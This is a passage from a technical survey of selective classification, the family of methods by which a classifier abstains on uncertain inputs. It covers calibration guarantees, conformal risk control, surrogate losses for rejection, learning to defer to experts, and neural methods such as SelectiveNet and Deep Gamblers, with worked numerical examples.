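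The sequence must start at a threshold that accepts enough examples to pass. For a 1% target and δ = 0.001, a starting threshold that accepts fewer than 688 examples always fails, and the procedure ends without certifying any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them.

They tried bounds that hold for all thresholds at once too, and found that these performed much worse than the tests.

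### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, also gives guarantees from calibration data, but it outputs a set of labels. The designer scores each calibration example by how badly its true label fits the input. With n examples and an error level α, the cutoff is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new example comes from the same population, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so the set misses the true label with probability at most α.

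In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, not the share of inputs answered. The guarantee limits the rate of sets that miss the true label to α across all inputs together. If a system answers only when the set contains a single label, and this happens for a share φ of inputs, all the misses could fall on those inputs. The selective risk could then be as high as α/φ, which is 20% when α = 10% and half the inputs are answered. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version whose guarantee applies only to the selected inputs, but it is still a guarantee about sets of labels.

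Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other losses, as long as the loss on each example never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Joint error qualifies, because raising the threshold can only remove wrong answers. The designer picks the lowest threshold at which

(number of answered errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 accounts for a possible error on the new input. With a 1% limit, the system may make up to nine errors on 999 calibration examples.

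Joint error is easier to control than selective risk, but the guarantee is much weaker at low coverage. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) limited the joint error of a system that classifies requests to digital assistants. On one small dataset, the best method guaranteed a joint error of at most 10% at 18.5% coverage, which would allow a selective risk of up to 54% (10% divided by 18.5%).

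Selective risk, by contrast, can rise with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without the condition on the loss, conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adapts the method to selective risk. It assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α, the target error rate, to a rejection, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The guarantee then needs a correction for how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration example. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. It moved the error rate from slightly above the target to slightly below it, while the error rate with Learn then Test was further below. However, the correction is estimated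 from resampled data, and Angelopoulos has no proof that it is always large enough.

Conformal guarantees usually hold on average over calibration samples. An average selective risk of 1% could mean a risk of 0.5% for nine calibration samples in ten and 5.5% for the tenth, and a designer who calibrates once could get the tenth. A guarantee with δ = 0.001 limits how often this happens, so it needs a larger margin.

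| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, or SGR with a safe search | Selective risk | With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples |
| Conformal prediction | Share of all inputs whose label set misses the true label | On average |
| Conformal risk control | A loss that never rises with caution, such as joint error | On average |
| Angelopoulos's 2026 version | Selective risk | On average, if the correction is large enough |

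### Limits of every version

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration examples. Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, applied SGR with δ = 0.001 to half-hourly price moves of metal futures. Market behaviour changes over time and neighbouring periods are related, so the stated probability means little there. A change in the population can break the guarantee even when the proof is sound. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, methods with a δ of 10% missed their targets in up to 30% of trials when the test data came from new groups.

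The guarantees limit an average error rate, so they don't cover an individual input or a particular group. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images with a 20% target for all image generators together. Among the images the system accepted as real, the share of fakes was at most 2% for two of the generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. A designer can calibrate each known group separately, but then each group needs enough examples of its own.

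A limit on selective risk doesn't guarantee that the system will answer many inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) adds a guaranteed minimum coverage. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the algorithm reports that the task is infeasible. The designer then knows that the score is too weak or the calibration set too small, but the report can't raise coverage. Zhou and Wang's detectors of faulty machine sounds ranked inputs only slightly better than chance, and for risk targets of up to 20%, every method with a valid guarantee rejected almost all inputs.

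## Training losses for classifiers that may reject

A designer can build the reject option into training instead of adding a score and a threshold to a finished classifier. The natural goal is to minimise the loss behind Chow's rule, which is 1 for each wrong answer and c for each rejection. That loss is too hard to minimise directly, so the designer needs a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise and should lead to the same decisions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, several surrogates lead to Chow's rule, but so does ordinary training followed by Chow's threshold. A special loss is therefore worth using only if it works better when data or the model is limited.

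### What a surrogate has to do

Training usually changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which lowers the average loss. But the loss on a single example is always 0, c or 1, and a tiny change in the weights rarely changes any decision. The average loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weights. Searching for the best combination of decisions instead is computationally hard for most types of model.

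A good surrogate has a useful slope and, ideally, is convex, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. It should also be consistent, meaning that minimizing its average also minimizes the average of the loss it replaces.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. Its average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the posteriors, and rejecting inputs whose highest probability is below 1 − c then gives Chow's rule. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that if the average cross-entropy is within t of its minimum, the average cost is within √(2t) of its minimum. For t = 0.01 the bound is 0.14, which is a weak guarantee when rejecting every input gives an average cost of only 0.2.

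### A hinge with a steeper side

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a classifier can output one number f(x) and predict its sign. The margin z = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. Support vector machine classifiers minimise the hinge loss, which is 0 for margins above 1 and rises linearly, with slope 1, as the margin falls below 1.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, made the line steeper for wrong predictions:

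- 0 if z ≥ 1
- 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- 1 − ((1 − c)/c)·z if z < 0.

For c = 0.2, the steeper slope is 4. The loss is 0 for margins of 1 or more, rises to 1 as the margin falls to 0, and then rises four times as fast, reaching 5 at a margin of −1.

Suppose class +1 has posterior p at some input. The expected loss is piecewise linear in f, with corners at f = −1, 0 and +1, so its minimum is at one of these corners. Its values are p/c at −1, 1 at 0, and (1 − p)/c at +1. Multiplying these values by c gives p, c and 1 − p, the expected costs of answering "−1", rejecting and answering "+1". The lowest corner therefore corresponds to the decision that Chow's rule makes.

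| Posterior of class +1 | Loss at f = −1 | Loss at f = 0 | Loss at f = +1 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | answer "+1" |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | reject |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | answer "−1" |

With the ordinary hinge loss, the expected loss at outputs −1, 0 and +1 is 2p, 1 and 2(1 − p), where p is the posterior probability of the positive class. The best output is therefore +1 whenever p is above one half, so no threshold on the output could separate a posterior of 0.55 from one of 0.95.

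A trained classifier rarely outputs exactly −1, 0 or +1, so the system rejects when |f(x)| is at most some threshold δ. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that at δ = 1/2, the cost's excess over its minimum is at most 2c times the surrogate's excess over its own. If c = 0.2 and the surrogate is within 0.01 of its minimum, the cost is within 0.004 of its minimum, which is a far tighter guarantee than cross-entropy has. However, the two losses have different scales, so getting within 0.01 of the minimum may not be equally hard for both.

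Because the loss includes c, changing the rejection cost requires retraining. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, f(x) estimates the log-odds, so the designer can train once and reject when |f(x)| is below ln((1 − c)/c), which is 1.39 for c = 0.2. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) still argues for hinge-type losses, on the grounds that the task does not require estimating the whole posterior.

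### A separate rejection function

Bartlett and Wegkamp's system rejects inputs close to the boundary between its two answers. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) showed that this can be the wrong place to reject when the predictor comes from a limited family, such as straight lines. Their example has a single measurement x, and the version below adds numbers.

Let x be uniformly distributed between −3 and 3. Labels are positive or negative with equal probability below −1, always negative between −1 and 0, and always positive above 0. The best linear predictor is h(x) = x, which makes no mistakes above −1. With c = 0.2, the classifier should reject every input below −1. But a threshold on |h(x)| first rejects inputs around 0, where the predictor is always right, and continues to accept inputs near −3, where the labels are random.

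| System | What it rejects | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) = x with its best threshold | nothing | 0.167 |
| h(x) = x + 1.5 with threshold 1.5 | x from −3 to 0 | 0.100 |
| h(x) = x with a separate rejection function r(x) = x + 1 | x below −1 | 0.067 |

The middle row shows that choosing the line and threshold together helps, even though x + 1.5 is a worse predictor than x on its own. This choice still needlessly rejects inputs between −1 and 0. A separate function r, which rejects when r(x) ≤ 0, avoids these rejections. A predictor flexible enough to learn the posterior would also avoid them, since the posterior is 0.5 throughout the coin-flip region.

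To train h and r together, Cortes and colleagues minimise

max{ 1 + (r(x) − y·h(x))/2, c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 }.

The first term is large when r favours answering and h has the wrong sign. The second term grows as r moves towards rejection. The minimum expected loss over h and r is (3 − 2c) times the smallest of p, c and 1 − p, so this surrogate also leads to Chow's rule.

They compared it with Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge on seven small public datasets, using kernel methods, which allow curved boundaries. The table shows their results for c = 0.25.

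| Dataset | Cost, hinge | Cost, separate rejector | Rejected, hinge | Rejected, separate rejector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 7% | 4% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 6% | 70% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 14% | 17% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |

The separate rejector had a lower cost on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Rejecting everything would give a cost of 0.25, so neither method helped much on liver, and the hinge had a higher cost than that on haberman. The pima row contains a mistake, because rejecting 70% of inputs already adds 0.175 to the cost. Adding the published error rate gives a cost of 0.218, still below the hinge's.

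Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the hinge's threshold until both methods rejected equally often, and reported much lower errors for their own method. That comparison is unreliable because it mixes two measures of error. Their method's published errors are consistent with the published costs only if they are joint errors. But the hinge's 29% error on liver, with 98% of inputs rejected, must be selective risk, because joint error could not exceed 2%.

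### More than two classes

Ni and colleagues tried to extend the separate rejector to K classes and found an obstacle. Chow's rule depends only on the largest posterior, but a surrogate that trains r directly usually also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. This division can vary only with three or more classes, because with two, the largest posterior determines the other.

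When c = 0.2, inputs with posteriors (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) are both on the border between answering and rejecting, so r should be 0 for both. One natural surrogate, built from exponential losses, has two constants whose ratio the designer can adjust to make r equal 0, but the first input requires a ratio of 4 and the second about 6.7. With ten classes, the required ratios range from 4 to 20. If the ratio is too low, the system rejects inputs it should answer, and if it is too high, the system answers inputs it should reject.

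Their simulations with eight classes showed both problems. At c = 0.4, a related surrogate rejected no inputs with one setting and 29% with the other. Cross-entropy with a threshold rejected 17% and came closest to the lowest possible cost. On five real datasets, cross-entropy was the best method or close to it. On the yeast dataset of proteins in ten classes, the separate rejectors rejected every test input even at c = 0.4, while cross-entropy answered some inputs with 77% accuracy.

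These results contrast with those of Cortes and colleagues, whose baseline used the hinge loss rather than cross-entropy. Ni and colleagues also used small neural networks, which can often estimate posteriors better than a linear model.

Ni and colleagues left open whether any consistent surrogate exists for a separate multi-class rejector, although later work sometimes cites them as proving that none does. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) shows that such surrogates exist, but the underlying classification loss must meet a certain condition. Three common losses, including a multi-class hinge, meet this condition, but the exponential loss does not.

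### Rejection as an extra class

A simpler method adds "reject" to the list of labels and trains an ordinary classifier with K + 1 classes. No training example has "reject" as its true label, so the loss has to supply a reason to choose it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derive one by rewriting the cost of a decision as

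[1 if the decision is not y] + (1 − c)·[1 if the decision is not "reject"] − (1 − c).

For c = 0.2, a right answer gives 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, a rejection gives 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a wrong answer gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1. The last term is constant, so training can ignore it. What remains is an ordinary classification problem in which every example appears twice, once with its true label and once, with weight 1 − c, under the label "reject". Replacing each count with a standard classification loss ℓ gives the surrogate

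ℓ(y) + (1 − c)·ℓ(reject).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced the version with cross-entropy. If q_k is the network's output for label k after the softmax, the loss is −ln q_y − (1 − c) ln q_reject. With p_k as the posterior of label k, the average is lowest when

q_k = p_k/(2 − c) and q_reject = (1 − c)/(2 − c).

All outputs have the same denominator, so "reject" has the largest output exactly when every posterior is below 1 − c.

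Suppose c = 0.2 and the posteriors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best outputs are 0.389, 0.111 and 0.056 for the labels and 0.444 for "reject", so the system rejects. If the true label is the first, the loss is −ln 0.389 − 0.8 ln 0.444 = 0.94 + 0.65 = 1.59. The average loss over the three labels, weighted by their posteriors, is 2.04. Outputs of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.35 would make the system answer with the first label, but their average loss is higher, at 2.09.

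When c is small, a small fitting error could make a system trained with this surrogate reject an input whose label is certain. With c = 0.05, for example, the best outputs for such an input are 0.513 for the correct label and 0.487 for "reject".

An extra "reject" class can also handle the one-dimensional example. If the scores are x for "+1", 0 for "−1" and −1 − x for "reject", choosing the class with the largest score gives the right decision for every x. But *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) gives another example in which the extra class needs more complicated scoring functions than a separate rejector does.

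### Checking each class against the threshold

When c is below one half, at most one posterior can exceed 1 − c, so the system can check each class separately without finding the largest posterior. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to split the problem into K two-class problems. Classifier k predicts whether the input belongs to class k, with a weight of 1 − c on false positives and c on false negatives. It should predict yes when c·p_k exceeds (1 − c)(1 − p_k), which simplifies to p_k > 1 − c. The system rejects the input if every classifier predicts no.

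Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained a similar result with hinge losses. The Crammer–Singer loss, a multi-class hinge, penalises an example unless its true label scores at least 1 more than every other label. The expected loss is 2(1 − p_k) if label k scores 1 and all the others 0, and it is 1 if all scores are equal, so favouring label k is better only when p_k is above one half. When no label has a majority, training may therefore produce a tie, which is a defect in ordinary classification. But at c = 0.5, the system should reject exactly those inputs, and it can do so by rejecting near-ties.

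Ramaswamy and colleagues also designed a surrogate that needs far fewer functions. Each class gets a code of plus and minus signs, and the system learns one function per position in the code. With four classes, the signs of two functions identify the class, and the system rejects if either function's value is close to zero. A problem with 1,000 classes needs only 10 functions, whereas a consistent convex surrogate for ordinary classification needs at least 999. They extended all three of their surrogates to rejection costs below one half. They suspect that costs above one half make the problem fundamentally harder, because several posteriors can then exceed 1 − c.

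### What H-consistency adds

Consistency describes only what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, not how close the loss must get. It also allows the model to be any function, whereas a designer trains a particular family H, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. An H-consistency bound is an inequality that holds for every model in H at any distance from the minimum.

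Mao and colleagues proved such bounds for the extra-class surrogate with a family of losses:

ℓ_μ(k) = (1 − q_k^(μ−1))/(μ − 1), or −ln q_k when μ = 1.

Yuzhou Cao and colleagues showed in 2022 that many losses besides cross-entropy are consistent when used in this surrogate. They used μ = 1.7 in their experiments.

For a model h in H, let C(h) be its average cost and S(h) its average surrogate loss. Let C* and S* be the lowest values that any single model in H achieves. The theorem also uses the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss of any single model in H minus the lowest average loss possible if we could choose a different model from H for each input. Let M_C be this gap for the cost and M_S for the surrogate loss. In the one-dimensional example, the best single line with a threshold has an average cost of 0.100, and choosing a new line and threshold for each input would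 reduce it to 0.067, so M_C is 0.033.

The theorem assumes that H is symmetric, meaning that the same scoring functions are available for every label, and complete, meaning that the scores can take any real value. Then for every distribution of the data and every h in H,

C(h) − C* + M_C ≤ Γ(S(h) − S* + M_S),

where Γ(t) is

- √((2 − c)·2^μ·(2 − μ)·t) for 0 ≤ μ < 1
- √(2(2 − c)(K + 1)^(μ−1)·t) for 1 ≤ μ < 2
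- (μ − 1)(K + 1)^(μ−1)·t for μ ≥ 2.

For cross-entropy at c = 0.2, this becomes √(3.6t). If both gaps are zero and the surrogate is within 0.01 of its minimum, the cost is within 0.19 of the best in the family. This guarantee is weak, since rejecting every input gives a cost of 0.2. Guaranteeing a cost within 0.01 of the best requires a surrogate within about 0.00003 of its minimum.

The gaps are zero if H contains all functions, but for a limited family M_S can be large, and more training doesn't reduce it. The designer usually can't measure M_S, because that requires the true posteriors. The theorem doesn't show that training will get close to S*. Mao and colleagues add a bound for finite samples, but it applies to the model with the lowest surrogate loss on the training data, and training a neural network may not find that model. The theorem also assumes completeness, which fails if the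 designer limits the size of a linear model's weights, because the scores then have a maximum.

### Training the rejector second

Mao and colleagues also propose a two-stage method. The designer trains an ordinary classifier, freezes it, and then trains only a score for "reject". Let s be this score minus the classifier's highest score, so that the system rejects when s ≥ 0. The loss is

[1 if the classifier is wrong]·e^(−s) + c·e^s.

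If the classifier is wrong with probability e(x) at input x, the best value of s is ½ ln(e(x)/c), so the system rejects when e(x) is at least c. This rule is right for this classifier, even if another classifier would make fewer mistakes.

They compared this method with the extra-class surrogate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The table gives the average cost.

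| Dataset | Reject everything | Extra class, μ = 1 | Extra class, μ = 1.7 | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.48% | 3.62% | 3.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.54% |
| SVHN | 3% | 1.61% | 2.16% | 0.93% |

The two-stage method had the lowest cost each time. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate with μ = 1.7 did no better than a system that rejects every image. Mao and colleagues partly attribute this to the factor (K + 1)^(μ−1) in their bound, which grows with the number of classes. This factor can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes, and μ = 1.7 was better on one and worse on the other. An upper bound also doesn't determine which loss will do better in practice.

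The table leaves out the most important comparison, cross-entropy with a simple threshold. Mao and colleagues, citing Cao and colleagues, say it usually does worse than the extra-class losses. But Ni and colleagues found it hard to beat, and the success of the two-stage method also suggests that ordinary training is a good start. The second stage, however, learns from the classifier's mistakes, so a network that fits its training data perfectly needs fresh examples for that stage.

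Density ratios offer another way to add rejection to a trained predictor. In a 2024 approach, the designer looks for an ideal distribution of inputs that stays close to the real distribution but gives the predictor a lower average loss. The system rejects inputs that are much rarer under the ideal distribution than under the real one. If the designer measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio of ideal to real density at x is proportional to e^(−R(x)/λ), where R(x) is the conditional risk and λ controls how close the distributions must be. The ratio falls as the risk rises, so a threshold on it can reproduce Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* extends the ideal distribution to inputs and labels together. For a variant of the logarithmic loss, this gives a rule that generally rejects fewer inputs than Chow's.

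### Deferring to an expert

So far, the rejection cost has been the same for every input. Learning to defer is the task of training a system to decide when to pass an input to a human expert. The rejection cost then depends on how often the expert is wrong on inputs like x. If consulting the expert adds no other cost, the rejection cost is c(x), the expert's probability of error at x. The best rule is still to answer when the largest posterior exceeds 1 − c(x), which is now the expert's probability of being right.

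Mozannar and Sontag designed their loss for this problem. The designer knows the expert's answer to each training example. The loss is −ln q_y if the expert is wrong and −ln q_y − ln q_reject if the expert is right. On average, the −ln q_reject term has weight 1 − c(x), so this loss is the extra-class surrogate with a cost that varies by input.

The baseline for comparison trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then uses whichever has the higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest, accuracy was 70.1% with the new loss and 62.3% with the baseline. Having to train two networks on the same small dataset probably explains part of the baseline's lower accuracy.

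Another test simulated the expert with labels that people had given to CIFAR-10 images, which were right 95.2% of the time. The new loss deferred 48% of images to this simulated annotator and achieved 96.3% accuracy, while the baseline deferred 21% and achieved 95.1%, slightly below the annotator alone. The better choice depends on what the annotator's time costs, because the baseline needed less than half as much of it.

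Consistency can matter little when the model is limited, as a simulation with linear models shows. The data had two groups, and the expert was good at only one. The best strategy was to fit the classifier to the other group and leave the first to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag multiplied the −ln q_y term by a weight α on examples that the expert got right. The consistent loss, with α = 1, did no better than the baseline because the linear model still tried to fit both groups. With α = 0, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

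Setting α = 0 makes the loss inconsistent. Suppose the expert is right 60% of the time regardless of the label, and the most likely label at some input has a posterior probability of 0.9. The loss gives that label a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and deferral a weight of 0.6, so the system defers even though the classifier is more reliable. This did no harm in the simulation because the expert was good at exactly the group that the linear model had to ignore. Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing α on held-out data.

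Realizable H-consistency is defined for a limited family of models. It requires that if some system in the family has zero cost, minimising the surrogate leads to a system whose cost is close to zero. With a fixed positive rejection cost, zero cost means answering everything correctly, so the property does not apply to problems where rejection is useful. With deferral, it can apply when a classifier and an expert together make no mistakes, even if each would make some alone. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the extra-class losses for deferral lack this property even with a single expert. Minimising one of them can therefore fail to find an error-free way to divide the work between classifier and expert, even when the model family contains one.

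## Neural networks trained together with their selector

The surrogate losses in the previous section need a rejection cost. A network can instead learn to predict and reject in one training run with a coverage target, or with coverage chosen after training. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue in *SelectiveNet* that a network that will answer only half its inputs should do better if it uses no capacity on the other half. They compare it to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions, each on a different topic, and who should get a better grade by studying only the five easiest topics than by studying all ten. Early experiments found that joint training reduced errors, but later ones found that the learned selector often ranks inputs worse than the same network's largest softmax output.

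### SelectiveNet's three heads

SelectiveNet is an ordinary network body with three output heads:

- The prediction head f gives the label, or a number in regression.
- The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if it is above 0.5.
- The auxiliary head h performs the same task as f, but only during training.

Take a batch of m examples, where ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on example i (cross-entropy, for instance) and gᵢ is the selection head's output. The batch's coverage is φ = Σgᵢ/m, and its selective risk is r = Σgᵢℓᵢ/Σgᵢ. For a target coverage ω, the training loss is

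L = α·[r + λ·max(0, ω − φ)²] + (1 − α)·(average loss of the auxiliary head).

Geifman and El-Yaniv set α = 0.5 and λ = 32. The following example uses invented numbers for a batch of four, with a target coverage of 70%.

| Example | True label's probability, prediction head | Loss | g | Weight in selective risk | True label's probability, auxiliary head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.9 | 0.105 |
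| 2 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.6 | 23% | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2 | 8% | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The values of g add up to 2.6, so coverage is 0.65 and the selective risk is 1.172/2.6 = 0.451. The penalty for missing the coverage target is 32 × 0.05² = 0.08. The auxiliary head's average loss is 0.691, so the total loss is 0.5 × (0.451 + 0.08) + 0.5 × 0.691 = 0.611.

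Raising gᵢ increases the selective risk if ℓᵢ is above r and reduces it if ℓᵢ is below r. Without the penalty, training would therefore raise g for examples 1 and 2 and lower it for examples 3 and 4. While coverage is below the target, the penalty pushes every g up equally. Setting the combined slope to zero gives a break-even loss of

r + 2λφ(ω − φ),

and training raises g for every example whose loss is below this value. Here it is 0.451 + 2.08 = 2.53, so g rises even for example 4. Once coverage reaches 70%, the penalty disappears, the break-even loss drops back to r, and the harder examples lose ground again.

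The selection head also changes what the prediction head learns. Example 4 has a weight of 8% in the selective risk, compared with 25% in ordinary training. The method is meant to reduce the weight of such examples, but early in training a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned the example yet. The network could then fail to learn examples that it would otherwise have learned later. Geifman and El-Yaniv added the auxiliary head to prevent this, because it gives every example equal weight in training the shared body.

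### Correcting the coverage

A SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 75% coverage classified 80% of the test images, and one trained for 95% coverage classified 91%. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold for softmax response on the training data, its coverage was further from the target, at 64% instead of 75%.

The remedy is to replace the cut-off of 0.5 with a threshold chosen so that a share ω of n new inputs score above it. These inputs don't need labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of ω. For 5,000 inputs and δ = 0.001, that is 2.8 percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a threshold fixed in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same formula for all thresholds at once, so the result also holds for a threshold chosen from the data.

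The table shows selective risk on CIFAR-10 after this correction, in per cent. All the networks have the VGG-16 architecture.

| Coverage | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet trained for this coverage | SelectiveNet trained for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 1.78 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
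| 70% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

SelectiveNet had the lowest error at every coverage, although at 70% coverage it made about 7 fewer errors than softmax response on the 7,000 images answered. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, its error was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for softmax response and 0.55% for dropout. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, it had no advantage at 95% coverage and a small one at lower coverage.

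In principle, SelectiveNet needs a new network for each coverage target, but in the last column a single network did almost as well as five specialised ones. This fits poorly with the exam analogy, in which the benefit comes from preparing for a particular share of the questions. Specialisation did matter further from the target, where a network trained for 90% coverage had an error of 0.51% at 70% coverage, worse than softmax response.

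### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, train rejection without a coverage target. Their loss comes from a betting problem. A gambler has one dollar for a race with K horses, one per label, and splits it into bets q₁, …, q_K and a reserve q_reject. If horse y wins, the bet on it pays o dollars for each dollar, and the other bets pay nothing. The gambler ends up with o·q_y + q_reject. Over many races these amounts multiply, so the best long-run strategy maximises the average logarithm. The network has K + 1 softmax outputs, and its loss is

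−ln(o·q_y + q_reject).

The payoff o must lie between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the network should never bet. If o is above K, spreading the money evenly over all the horses always makes a profit, so the network should never hold any back.

When the true posteriors are known, it is best to keep the whole dollar unless p_max is above 1/o. If only one label is worth a bet, the best reserve is o(1 − p_max)/(o − 1). The reserve falls as p_max rises, so ranking these inputs by reserve gives the same order as Chow's rule.

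The ranking can go wrong when two labels are worth a bet. Take a payoff of 2.2 and two of the inputs used earlier to compare softmax scores:

| Input | Posteriors | Best bets | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.20, 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27, 0, 0 | 0.73 |

The system would reject B before A, although its top label is right 60% of the time on B and only 50% on A. Bets on two labels cover 95% of the outcomes for A, so the gambler can safely risk more money there. But a classifier must name one label and gets no credit for its second choice.

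Liu and colleagues attribute the method's benefit to a better internal representation, which the network develops by learning more from examples it is sure about and less from doubtful ones. They note that the learned reserve isn't essential, since the best reserve can be calculated from the predicted probabilities without training. For example, if the network gives the true label 0.1 and the reserve 0.6, the slope of the loss with respect to the true label's output has a magnitude of 2.7 at a payoff of 2.2, compared with 10 under cross-entropy.

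A low payoff can make the network abstain on every input. This happened on CIFAR-10 at payoffs below 6.3, so Liu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching to the new loss.

The designer can use the same network at every coverage by moving the threshold on the reserve. With a payoff of 2.2, the error on CIFAR-10 was 2.19% at 90% coverage, better than SelectiveNet's 2.43%. At 70% coverage it was 0.43%, worse than SelectiveNet's 0.32% and no better than softmax response. Choosing a separate payoff for each coverage on validation data didn't reduce the test error. The network was also more accurate at full coverage, with an error of 6.12% compared with 6.79% for the ordinary network.

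### Self-adaptive training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, start from the problem of wrong training labels. They randomly corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained an ordinary network on the result. Partway through training, the network's predictions matched the original labels on about 80% of the training set, even though only about 60% of the labels it was trained on were correct. Later the network memorised the wrong labels. The paper's method uses the network's own predictions to correct the labels before this happens.

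Each example has a target, a list of probabilities that starts with 1 on the recorded label. By default, the targets stay fixed for 60 epochs. After that, each epoch updates them to

new target = 0.9 × old target + 0.1 × current prediction.

If the network keeps giving the recorded label a probability of 0.2, the target for that label falls to 0.48 after ten updates and 0.30 after twenty. Each prediction changes the target only slightly, so it takes repeated predictions against the label to override it.

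For selective classification, Huang and colleagues add a "reject" output. If t is the current target for the recorded label y, the loss is

−t·ln q_y − (1 − t)·ln q_reject.

For a fixed t, the best outputs are q_y = t and q_reject = 1 − t, so any probability taken from the label goes to rejection. Training updates the classifier, the "reject" output and the targets together. The loss doesn't include a coverage target, so one network works for all thresholds.

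When 40% of the training labels were random, the version without a "reject" output reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training stopped early. In selective classification, Huang and colleagues report errors up to 50% lower than the previous best on two datasets. As with Deep Gamblers, part of that reduction could come from a better classifier.

### One-sided prediction

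In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) train without a selection function. For each class, they look for the largest region of inputs that contains few examples of other classes, and the system rejects inputs outside all the regions. The target ε limits the joint error. In one of their examples, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the posterior of class 1 is x. The best system answers "class 1" above 1 − √ε and "class 0" below √ε, so its coverage is 2√ε. A 1% target allows 20% coverage, with a selective risk of 5%.

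The regions of different classes must not overlap, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. Gangrade and colleagues drop this condition, so each class becomes a separate "one-sided" problem. They then assign any input in an overlap to one of its classes. An input in two regions is an error for at least one of them, and the errors of all regions add up to at most ε, so removing the overlaps reduces coverage by at most ε. (Their theorem gives a looser bound of 2ε.) The approach therefore suits low error targets best.

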